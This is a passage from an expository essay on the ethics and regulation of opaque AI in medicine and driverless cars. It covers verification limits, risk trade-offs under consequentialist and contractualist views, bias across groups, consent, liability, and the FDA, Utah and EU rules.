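Suppose each measurement could be wrong by up to 0.05. Then x lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and y between 0.45 and 0.55. Since y is always below x, v stays at 0, so the score is at least the minimum of 2x − y, which is 2 × 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.95. The alarm therefore goes off for every combination of errors within that limit. If the errors could be as large as 0.1, the score could fall to 0.8, at x = 0.7 and y = 0.6, and a patient with those values would get no alarm.

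Engineers can do this for real networks by passing such ranges through each layer in turn. The ranges tend to widen at each layer because a simple method assumes that every quantity takes its worst value at once, even when that is impossible. In a large network, the ranges may become too wide to prove anything, and more exact methods can take far too long.

The main limitation, which faster computers would not remove, is that the proof does not show that this patient needs an alarm. It shows only that small measurement errors will not silence it. To prove that a network diagnoses sepsis correctly, engineers would need an exact definition of sepsis, and doctors have not settled on one. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 visits and counted 5,832 cases with one, 3,881 with another and 2,366 with the third. Even with an agreed definition, a proof about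 the network could not establish whether a patient has sepsis, because the network receives only measurements of the patient's body, and two patients with identical records may have different illnesses.

"Safe advice" is even harder to specify. Whether a chatbot can safely tell someone that their chest pain can wait until morning depends on the condition of their arteries and on whether they would go to hospital if the pain got worse. Even a proven limit on doses, like the drug pump's, does not guarantee that doses below it are right for the patient.

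### Waymo's case against a single network

Developers of driverless cars disagree about how checkable a system's parts should be. In a pure "end-to-end" system, one network takes in raw sensor data and puts out steering commands. Waymo argues that such a network is a black box and that nobody can build trust with one. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates on.

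Waymo uses a few large networks instead of a single one. One identifies objects such as cars and pedestrians, another interprets unusual situations, and a third uses their results to decide what to do. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that engineers can test these parts separately. If they know what was in a scene, they can check whether the first network found all of it.

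Checking whether a self-driving car detects pedestrians gives testers more data than waiting for crashes, because a car passes pedestrians all day but may drive millions of miles without crashing. If a system overlooks one pedestrian in 100,000, engineers could find the fault in recorded drives long before it hurt anyone. These checks have limits, because the system's parts also pass each other information in a form that the networks learned, which people can't simply read.

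Waymo also has a separate layer that monitors every path the driving system proposes and blocks any that would break a physical limit or a traffic law, or risk a collision. It did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes. Engineers can specify physical limits exactly, but the layer relies partly on AI, so it needs testing too. Its value depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the driving system. Suppose the driving system proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 decisions and the layer misses one dangerous path in 100. If their failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million decisions. If the layer instead misses half of the dangerous paths, perhaps because both systems learned from similar data, one gets through every 20,000 decisions.

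Waymo's rivals think a single network will drive better. Wayve, a London company that has raised $2.8 billion according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), says its network adapts more easily to new cities and road conditions. Tesla used to build separate modules. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that these were "so much easier to debug" but that human values were very hard to put into code. For example, a programmer would struggle to specify how far a car may cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room. Both companies expect large, simple systems trained on more data to outperform carefully designed ones, as they have in other areas of AI.

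Understanding AI considers the difference between Waymo's and Wayve's designs overstated. Waymo also trains its networks together, so that a bad driving decision leads to corrections in all of them, and Wayve's own diagrams include some kind of "safety expert sub-system". If Wayve needs separately testable parts before it can carry passengers without a driver, the two designs may end up much alike.

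Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has spent more than 15 years meeting them. Waymo's safety record is good evidence for its own design, but it can't show that a single network would do worse. That would take a comparable record from a rival, and Tesla's is still far too short. By the summer of 2026 its cars had driven 380,000 miles without human supervision, according to Electrek. Even if none of those miles had included an injury crash, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates above about eight injury crashes per million miles, at least twice the rate of human drivers.

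## Consent, fairness and responsibility

Even if testing had settled how safe a company's driverless cars are, a city would still have to decide whether it may save some people by a means that kills others. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people next year in a city of one million, and AI would kill 40 if it drove every car instead. Of those 40, 15 would have died anyway and 25 would have lived under human driving. Switching to AI would therefore save 85 people and kill 25 others.

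The 60 lives saved are a net figure, like the extra cures of Hinton's AI surgeon, so some people may die who would otherwise have lived. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this problem for driverless cars in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* (2013).

In practice, nobody could list the new victims, because any change to traffic alters who is where and when. If road deaths were completely random, nearly all of the AI's 40 victims would be new, as would nearly all victims after a city retimed its traffic lights. The existence of new victims therefore can't be a decisive objection, and it matters more who they are and why they die.

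### Saving 85 and killing 25

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they would choose the AI because it leads to 60 fewer deaths. In Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse call the prospect of eliminating human error the most important reason to replace human drivers. Critics object that consequentialism gives too little weight to who bears the risk. *Risk Ethics* explains that, under this reasoning, a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another, and exposing a stranger to danger is no worse than exposing yourself.

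Lin imagines cars that save all 32,000 people who would have died on American roads in a year, but kill 31,000 others. A strict consequentialist should welcome the net gain of 1,000 lives, though many people would hesitate. Consequentialists could require two or three lives saved for each new victim, but Lin thinks any such ratio would be arbitrary.

Philosophers who think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one have some reason to want a ratio of lives saved to deaths caused. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) argues that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. She imagines the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track with five people on it and a track with one. He will kill someone whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible. She also imagines a hospital that could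 save five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill a sixth patient who can't be moved. Nobody intends that patient's death, but the hospital would be injuring one person to help others, and Foot thinks this makes the case different from sharing out a scarce drug.

Whether the city resembles her tram case or her hospital case depends on who is choosing. A commuter is like the tram driver, because her car might kill someone whether she drives it or the AI does. The manufacturer is more like the hospital, because it does not cause the 100 deaths under human driving but would cause the 40 under AI driving. City officials only choose which kind of driving to permit. It would be odd if the commuter could rightly use the cars and the officials could rightly permit them, but the manufacturer could not rightly sell them.

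One could try to put a number on the difference. If causing a death is k times as bad as failing to prevent one, the cars are justified when

85 > 25k, which means k < 3.4.

Someone who thinks killing is twice as bad would accept the city's cars but reject those in Lin's extreme case, where the limit on k is 32,000 / 31,000, or about 1.03.

However, no single value of k fits people's judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the tram case, in which a bystander, not the driver, can turn the tram away from five people and towards one. Most people think the bystander may do this, which suggests that k is below 5. But making the gas would also save five people and kill one, so if the hospital may not make it, k must be above 5. One explanation is that the bystander redirects an existing danger while the hospital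 creates a new one. Driverless cars replace an existing danger with a smaller one, so they seem closer to the bystander's case.

Thomson later decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley. She argued that people who would not sacrifice themselves to save the five are not entitled to sacrifice a stranger. Frances Kamm gives a simpler reason to think that causing death is somewhat worse than allowing it. If there were five people on each track, the bystander clearly should not turn the trolley, even though five people would die either way. By the same reasoning, a city should not switch to AI that kills as many people as human drivers do.

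A complete ban on killing some people to save more would be unworkable. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles that forbid adding up harms and benefits work only in a few unusual cases. If these principles were applied to ordinary activities that carry some risk to others, "they would rule out all action". For example, a city could not run ambulances, because one will eventually hit a pedestrian.

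The 85 people whom the AI would save may also have a complaint if the city bans it. Elizabeth Anscombe, in a reply printed after Foot's essay, argues that a doctor who gives a scarce drug to one patient instead of five wrongs nobody, since none of the five could say the doctor owed it to them, but that if the doctor gives it to no one, all the patients can complain. A city that bans the cars and does nothing else about road deaths is like the doctor who leaves the drug unused, though the comparison is imperfect because the drug, unlike the cars, does not kill anybody.

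### Judging each person's prospects beforehand

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is right if it can be justified to every individual. They do not allow many small benefits to outweigh one person's much larger loss. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, examines Johann Frick's "ex ante" version, which compares people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed.

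Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg in each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Rüger values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 for each child, and the safe one has a value of 8. If the risky vaccine is chosen, about 1,000 children will die, but their parents can be told that it was in each child's best interest at the time.

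The same reasoning supports the city's cars. Each resident's risk of dying on the road falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. The risk fell even for the 25 new victims, since nobody could have picked them out in advance. Scanlon originally compared outcomes rather than risks. On that approach, someone has the strongest possible complaint under either kind of driving, because someone dies under both. Contractualists would then need a further rule to choose between them, such as saving the greater number when complaints are equally strong. Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting Frick.

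Rüger objects that Frick's version makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot Zeta, whose box is ordinary glass, or shoot at the other 25, whose boxes are heavy glass. The heavy glass would stop the bullets, but splinters would disfigure the people inside, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would save Zeta, because her loss is much greater than anyone else's.

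Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is behind the ordinary glass. Each hostage's expected well-being is

(25/26) × 10 + (1/26) × 0 ≈ 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary glass, and

(25/26) × 9.5 + (1/26) × 10 ≈ 9.52 if he fires at the heavy glass.

Frick's view now favours letting him kill whoever is behind the ordinary glass. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should make this right.

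His objection matters a great deal for opaque AI. The 25 new victims may look random but share something that the network handles badly, such as using a wheelchair. As long as nobody knows this, everyone's prospects seem to improve, so a developer could justify the cars more easily by not looking for the fault. Frick's partial answer is that there are reasonable limits on what people must spend to find out. He would use a vaccine that was certain to fail some unidentified children if identifying them were very expensive. But comparing a system's results across groups often costs little, and a city that has not done so can't claim that it acted in everyone's interest.

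### When the new victims come from one group

Suppose that 100,000 of the city's residents belong to a group that the AI detects poorly, and that 20 of the 25 new victims are from that group.

| | The group (100,000) | Everyone else (900,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with human drivers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Saved by the AI | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| Die either way | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| New victims | 20 | 5 | 25 |
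| Deaths with the AI | 22 | 18 | 40 |

The AI still prevents 60 deaths overall, so a consequentialist who counts only deaths would choose it. But group members' risk more than doubles, from 10 to 22 per 100,000, while everyone else's falls from 10 to 2.

Frick's contractualist now has to reject the cars. With the cars, each group member's chance of surviving the year would fall by 12 in 100,000, whereas everyone else's would fall by only 8 in 100,000 if the city kept human drivers. The group therefore has the stronger complaint, and it makes no difference that nine times as many people are on the other side. If only 15 of the new victims came from the group, the figures would be 7 for its members and about 7.4 for the others, so the contractualist would narrowly accept the cars. It seems strange that whether a city saves 60 lives should depend on which group five of the victims come from,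 but the view explains what the group could reasonably object to.

People who think that killing is worse than letting die would also be more troubled. Across the city, the AI saves more than three people for every new victim, but within the group it kills 20 new victims and saves only eight people.

Medical AI has often served some groups worse than others. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found that neural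 networks for reading chest X-rays were more likely to miss illness in Black, Hispanic and female patients, and in patients with public insurance for low-income people.

Researchers found both problems by comparing results across groups, without needing to understand how the systems reached each output. Blackman and Veerapen note that explainable systems have the same problem if their training data are poor, and one author they quote warns that vulnerable groups' records are often badly collected. But such comparisons cover only the groups that someone thinks to compare, and a small group may have too few patients for a reliable result.

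Prince and Savulescu would forbid a system that is accurate only for a privileged group. In a hospital, that may be too strict. If staff can use the system for patients it helps and rely on doctors for the others, nobody gets worse care than before. A ban would take away the first group's benefit without helping the second, although it would give the developer a stronger reason to fix the fault. Limiting the system to the people it helps is much harder on a road, because a car can't choose whom it meets. The company would have to make its cars drive more slowly, keep them out of some areas, or wait until it had fixed the fault.

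### What a patient must know

A patient can agree to a risk in a way that the city's residents cannot, but people disagree about whether her consent is informed when nobody can tell her how the system reached its recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen quote one side as saying that consent has only ever required patients to know the risks and benefits, not the mechanism. The other side argues that patients must know which facts about them the system relied on, because otherwise they can't weigh its advice against their own values.

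Blackman and Veerapen side with the first group. Patients already consent to treatment when their doctors don't know what caused the illness. If a doctor has other grounds for a treatment, she can explain those to the patient. If she has none, they argue, an explanation from the system would be useless because she couldn't assess it. This last claim is too strong, because a doctor who could not have chosen the treatment herself might still notice that the system had relied on a kidney operation the patient never had.

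A system's tested error rates are most of what a patient needs to know about its diagnosis, but an overall rate is not enough. Two systems might each be wrong about five patients in 100, one by sending healthy people for biopsies and the other by missing cancers. A patient should know which mistakes the system makes, how often it makes them with people like her, and how well she could expect to do without it. She should also know that the system is opaque, because some patients care about this and can then ask for a doctor's independent view.

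A patient who receives a treatment recommendation also needs to know the system's goal and how each option is likely to affect the things she cares about. A system that ranks cancer treatments needs a goal, such as the longest average survival. If she would rather have one good year than two bad ones, the top-ranked treatment could be wrong for her even if the system always ranks survival correctly. She can be given this information without anyone tracing the network's calculations.

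Her consent also depends on having a real alternative. Blackman and Veerapen quote an argument that patients lose opportunities to choose as opaque AI becomes more central to medicine. Another writer replies that the problem then is the lack of choice, not the opacity. That is right, but a hospital would create that lack of choice if adopting the system led it to stop employing the doctors who could give a second opinion.

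### Patients with no other option

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* accepts that patients who will certainly die without treatment may reasonably seek treatments with a very low chance of success, and considers any fixed cut-off, such as 1% or 0.1%, arbitrary. If an opaque system suggests a drug that might save 3% of these patients, much weaker evidence than usual can justify trying it, because there is no better-understood drug to compare it with.

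A dying patient can still lose her last good weeks to severe side effects, and according to the paper, it may be unreasonable to offer a treatment that is very likely to cause serious harm and very unlikely to work. Her consent also covers only herself. If her treatment takes the last bed in intensive care, another patient who needs that bed has to go without it.

Another danger is that the claim that nothing else will work may be wrong. The paper warns of self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, one in ten patients with a condition might survive if treatment continued. If doctors think the condition hopeless and withdraw treatment from 80 of 100 patients, all 80 might die while two of the other 20 survive. The records would then show 2% survival instead of 10%, and an AI trained on them would predict that treatment is nearly always futile. A patient who accepts a dangerous experiment because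 of that prediction has not really given informed consent.

Many of these patients are too ill to decide. Family members who speak for them get their wishes wrong in a third to a half of cases, according to research cited in the paper, and one study found that only 70% of the end-of-life preferences in advance directives were stable over time. The paper discusses a proposal to train an AI on a patient's own words and choices to predict what she would want. The AI might predict this better than her relatives, but even an accurate prediction that she would have agreed would not mean she had consented.

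### Why a pedestrian is different

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes first identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it, and who makes decisions about it. One person can have all three roles, and some combinations of roles are ethically worrying.

| | Exposed to the risk | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who agrees to use the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
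| Passenger in a driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian | Yes | Only if the streets become safer | Only as a voter |
| Company | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

Consent makes a risk acceptable because the person who bears it could have refused. A passenger can refuse to ride in a driverless car and take the bus, but a pedestrian can avoid sharing the road with driverless cars only by staying at home. Going outside isn't consent to that risk, and the passenger can't consent on the pedestrian's behalf. Likewise, the far larger number of people who might die in a catastrophe caused by general-purpose AI can't refuse the risk, and the AI's users can't consent for them.

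But pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, so requiring consent would rule out both kinds of driving. A more plausible test is whether the whole practice of driving, with its rules and precautions, benefits each person it endangers. The city's cars pass this test when the new victims are spread evenly and fail it when most come from one group. Pedestrians who become safer benefit from the cars, so the risk to them is not fully third-party risk. For a pedestrian whom the cars detect badly, neither consent nor benefit justifies the danger.

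Lin argues that nobody has a right not to be the victim of an accident, so the new victims' rights have not necessarily been violated. This is plausible when a crash results from bad luck, but much less plausible when the company knew its cars had a fault, such as driving into closed lanes, and kept them on the road.

Even passengers may not know what they are agreeing to. Lin gives the example of a car that swerves off the road to avoid a school bus, killing its own passenger. That may be the right choice, but he asks whether the passenger should have been told beforehand that the car might do this.

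### Whom to blame for an error

If a human driver runs over a pedestrian, the police can ask whether he was drunk or looking at his phone, but if an opaque system was driving, there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it, and that the makers of a machine that learns from experience often cannot. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

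A hospital could face the same problem. Suppose a well-tested alert fails to go off and a patient dies. The developer could not have predicted this failure, the hospital bought a system with a good record, and the doctor had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

One reply is that the developer can be responsible without having predicted this particular failure. If tests showed that the alert misses 2% of dying patients, the developer knew that some would die without an alert, and chose to sell it. It is responsible for making that choice reasonably, which includes testing the alert well and warning hospitals about the patients most at risk. A failure nobody could have prevented may leave no one to blame, but medicine already has such cases. When a properly tested and prescribed drug causes a rare fatal reaction, people do not usually conclude that doctors should never have used it. Sparrow's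 premise that somebody must be to blame is more convincing in war, where soldiers kill on purpose.

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that making passengers responsible for watching the road and intervening is fair only if they have a real chance to prevent the crash. The same principle should protect doctors. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen fears that doctors will practise "defensive medicine" by following an opaque system dogmatically. If hospitals blame doctors for every error they fail to catch and every correct warning they overrule, following the system may be the only safe choice for the doctor, even when it is not the safest for the patient.

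The victims need compensation whether or not anyone is to blame. The law could make developers pay for every death their systems cause, even if they were not careless. This would give them a strong reason to prevent deaths, but it might also keep a useful system off the road. Suppose the company in the invented city must pay $5 million for each of the 40 deaths, or $200 million a year, and expects to earn only $150 million before those payments. Because it receives nothing for the lives its cars save, it would stay out of the city, and 60 more people would die each year. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore ask whether the law should limit manufacturers' liability to help the technology develop.

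They also consider making the users of driverless cars pay, without treating them as guilty of anything. They favour sharing the cost among all users through a tax or compulsory insurance, because every user imposes a small risk on others and only bad luck determines whose car crashes. If people in the city drive 10 billion miles a year, a charge of two cents a mile would raise the $200 million. A no-fault fund like this would spare families having to prove what went wrong inside a network that even its designers can't follow. But a flat charge would do little to reward safer cars, so companies with worse records should pay more.

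Compensation also bears on the earlier argument about each person's prospects. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's kind of contractualism cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky activities should receive anything. On that view, if the cars improved everyone's prospects, the city has already justified them to the people who later died. Yet most people would think the city still owes their families something. The families may also want more than money. A fund can pay them without anyone finding out why the car failed, so someone must still have a duty to investigate, give the families an honest account and try to prevent it from happening again.

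### What the public prefers

People's answers about uninterpretable AI depend a good deal on the question. Nussberger and colleagues found that participants valued interpretability but gave priority to accuracy when they could not have both. *Perspectives of Patients About Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Khullar et al., 2022) reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed said they would be uncomfortable with a diagnosis from an AI that was right 90% of the time but could not explain its reasons. These findings are compatible because Khullar's respondents did not have to choose between that AI and a less accurate one, and those who were uncomfortable with it may still have preferred it.

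The Pew Research Center reported in 2023 that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Only 38% thought this would improve patients' health, while 33% thought it would worsen it. Much of the reluctance may therefore come from doubts about whether the systems work, which good trials could change, rather than from a settled view that people should accept less accurate care.

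Most people seem less worried than philosophers about a technology killing people who would have lived without it. Lin reports that the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith put a similar dilemma to his audiences, who were mostly unconcerned as long as the cars saved more people than they killed.

These preferences can help a hospital decide what to tell its patients and help a government write rules that people will accept. But they cannot settle whether it is right to impose a risk, partly because the people answering are often not the ones in danger. If everyone in the invented city voted according to their own chance of surviving the year, the cars that endanger one group would win by 900,000 votes to 100,000. The majority would become safer at the expense of the other 100,000 residents, whose risk of dying on the road would more than double.

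## What regulators require now

In practice, regulators rather than residents decide whether a company may sell a system, and few regulators require anyone to understand how it works. Most require evidence of results, though often weaker evidence than London wants, and some products face neither requirement.

| Product | Must people be able to understand it? | Must the company show results? |
|---|---|---|
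| Medical device reviewed by the FDA | No | Yes, but seldom patient outcomes |
| American decision software that is exempt from review | Yes, a clinician must be able to review its basis | No |
| Device in the FDA's pilot | No | Mostly after patients start using it |
| Medical device in the European Union | To some extent, from August 2028 | Yes |
| Medical device in Australia or the UK | No | Yes |
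| Driverless car in the UK | No | Yes, under a law not yet fully in force |
| Driverless car in the US | No | Not under federal law, though some states require permits |
| General-purpose chatbot sold without medical claims | No | No |

### Clearance by likeness

Most AI devices reach American hospitals through the 510(k) process, in which the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one and raise no different questions of safety. A program that finds strokes on brain scans can qualify by performing as well as an earlier program on a set of old scans, without the company having to explain how either program works. A device with no suitable predecessor gets a fuller review, and the riskiest kinds usually need their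 own clinical trials.

Small losses can add up under this system. Suppose the FDA accepts each new program if its stroke detection rate is at most two percentage points below that of the one before. If the first program detects 90% of strokes and each successor only just passes, the fifth successor detects 80%. The FDA also doesn't normally ask whether the first program helped patients, which is one reason so few AI devices have been tested in trials that measured patient outcomes.

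### Software that a doctor can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 comes closer than any other American law to requiring understanding. It exempts some decision-support software from FDA review. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional "independently review the basis" for them (statute quoted in Arnold & Porter, *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). It must not analyse medical images or patterns in signals.

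The Act does not ban opaque software, but it encourages developers to build software that a doctor can check, because they otherwise need FDA review. Rudin would probably like this incentive, but it is absent where neural networks are most useful. Software that reads mammograms or electrocardiograms needs FDA review regardless of how explainable it is.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the exemption without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the changes. The FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it will not enforce the rules against such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it does not define. It has also stopped treating every risk score as a device. A program that predicts heart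 trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test no longer needs review, but one that predicts it within the next 24 hours still does, because a doctor who has to act quickly has little time to check the program's reasoning. A sepsis alert would probably need review for the same reason.

The new guidance also calls for less detail about how the software works. A developer can summarize its general approach at a level that suits the user. Gonzalez and Newberger think companies with complex or secret algorithms will welcome this, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. The worry is justified, because a developer could describe the general approach by writing that a neural network learned from a million patient records, and this would not help a doctor check the score for the patient in front of her. If the FDA accepted such a summary, the software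 would reach patients without evidence that it works or a way for doctors to check the basis for its scores.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

According to MedTech Dive, most AI devices the FDA has authorized do not use generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that do, but it sets no rules. Its main proposal, as *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes it, is to judge risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from only informing, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. A chatbot that explains how to store insulin would be low on both scales, and one that changes the dose by itself would be high on both.

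The FDA is considering testing these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. Developers would first run the software on standard test cases, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the software silently alongside doctors, having actors play patients, or holding a prospective trial. These tests measure what the software does and don't require an explanation of how it works. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

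Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as medical devices and how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would require. The FDA's paper does state that the company selling a device must test the finished product, even if another company built the language model inside it. The maker of that model could voluntarily file information about it with the FDA.

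The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and much of the disagreement is about who and what the rules should cover. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants software outside the legal definition of a device left alone. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups want broader oversight, at least of generative AI for mental health. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products and federal and state regulators to run joint trial schemes (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. States license doctors and the FDA regulates products,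 but a system that acts alone resembles both a doctor and a product.

Where the FDA draws the boundary may matter more than how it arranges the two scales, because software outside the boundary needs no evidence. The FDA has made AI guidance a priority for its 2027 fiscal year, but an answer could still take a while. Covington points out that the main guidance took years after a similar discussion paper in 2019.

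### Patients first, authorization later

The FDA already accepts more uncertainty before sale in one pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which lets selected companies offer unauthorized devices through a new Medicare payment scheme. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the company must be based in the United States, and its device must be for certain common conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain or depression. The device must not have the potential to put patients at serious risk, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. The company must collect data on how patients fare, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorization eventually. The agency plans to accept at most about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine.

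In return, the FDA may choose not to enforce several rules, including those on authorization before sale, informed consent in research, and review by an ethics board. Providers must still tell patients that the device is part of a pilot and that the FDA will receive their data, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. A consent form for a clinical trial must normally also describe the foreseeable risks and the alternatives. The FDA says in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for these uses.

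By the end of August 2026 there were four participants. The most ambitious user of generative AI among them is Limbic's Unpacked, in which an AI voice gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to people with depression or anxiety. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA authorization, explains how the service works in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). Smaller programs check everything the patient says before it reaches a large language model, and pass patients who seem at risk to a human. Other programs check the model's reply before the patient hears it. Clinicians review the sessions and can take over. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders.

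Limbic has more evidence than most. In a randomized study, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same kind of model with Limbic's checks. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated the transcripts. The models with the checks averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' competence, compared with 3.2 for the models alone, and scored higher than the human therapists. But the study did not measure whether anyone got better, and the volunteers had said they were not at risk of harming themselves.

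The program that detects danger is less impressive. It scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. If the two kinds of error were equally common, it would miss about three in ten of the messages it should catch. Excluding suicidal patients makes this less dangerous, but a patient may become suicidal after treatment begins.

TEMPO follows RAND's reasoning more than London's, because companies gather much of their evidence while patients are using the devices. This is defensible for low-risk devices, but the data may be hard to interpret. The FDA suggests that companies propose performance goals and a plan for analysing outcomes, but its list of suggestions does not mention a comparison group. Many people with depression improve without treatment, so if half of Limbic's patients improved, nobody could tell from that figure how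 many the therapy had helped.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah went further in January 2026 and let an AI system take part in a medical decision that state law normally leaves to a professional. The system, made by Doctronic, issues 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and doctors review its output for the first 250 patients, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state can relax its own rules for such a trial for one to three years, but it cannot waive federal law.

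In May, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that a doctor would not have. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so Utah has begun an independent review.

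These figures measure agreement with doctors, who can also be wrong, and not patient outcomes. The first 250 patients were also too few to establish safety. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates of serious harm above about 1.2%, which is high for a routine renewal. The doctors and other clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the pilot had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). In May the state was still considering whether to require that the AI have access to a patient's existing health record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Without the record, the AI may miss a new illness that makes an old drug dangerous unless the patient mentions it.

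### The European Union

The EU regulates medical AI through two laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already applies, requires clinical evidence that a device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment also needs approval from an outside body. The regulation does not require anyone to explain the software's outputs.

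The second law, the AI Act of 2024, treats AI devices that need such approval as "high-risk". Three of its articles bear on opacity:

- Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer here is usually the hospital. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, when it may become dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.
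- Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and overrule or stop it.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that harm them, covering the part the AI played and the main reasons for the decision.

It is debatable how much Article 13 requires of a neural network. A preamble to the Act says that deployers should be able to understand how a system works, which suggests that a hospital needs more than a score and an error rate. But the article requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", so it allows for systems that cannot provide any. The second reading fits the text better. An opaque ward alert could comply if the hospital knew what the alert meant, how often it was wrong and for which patients, and if doctors were free to ignore it. Doctors would still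 have little basis for deciding when to overrule the alert, which is the choice that worries Lim and colleagues.

The right to an explanation covers a list of uses, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, but not medical devices in general. The Copenhagen alert would probably be on the list because it classifies emergency calls. A patient could then ask what part the alert had played, but not how the network had reached its answer.

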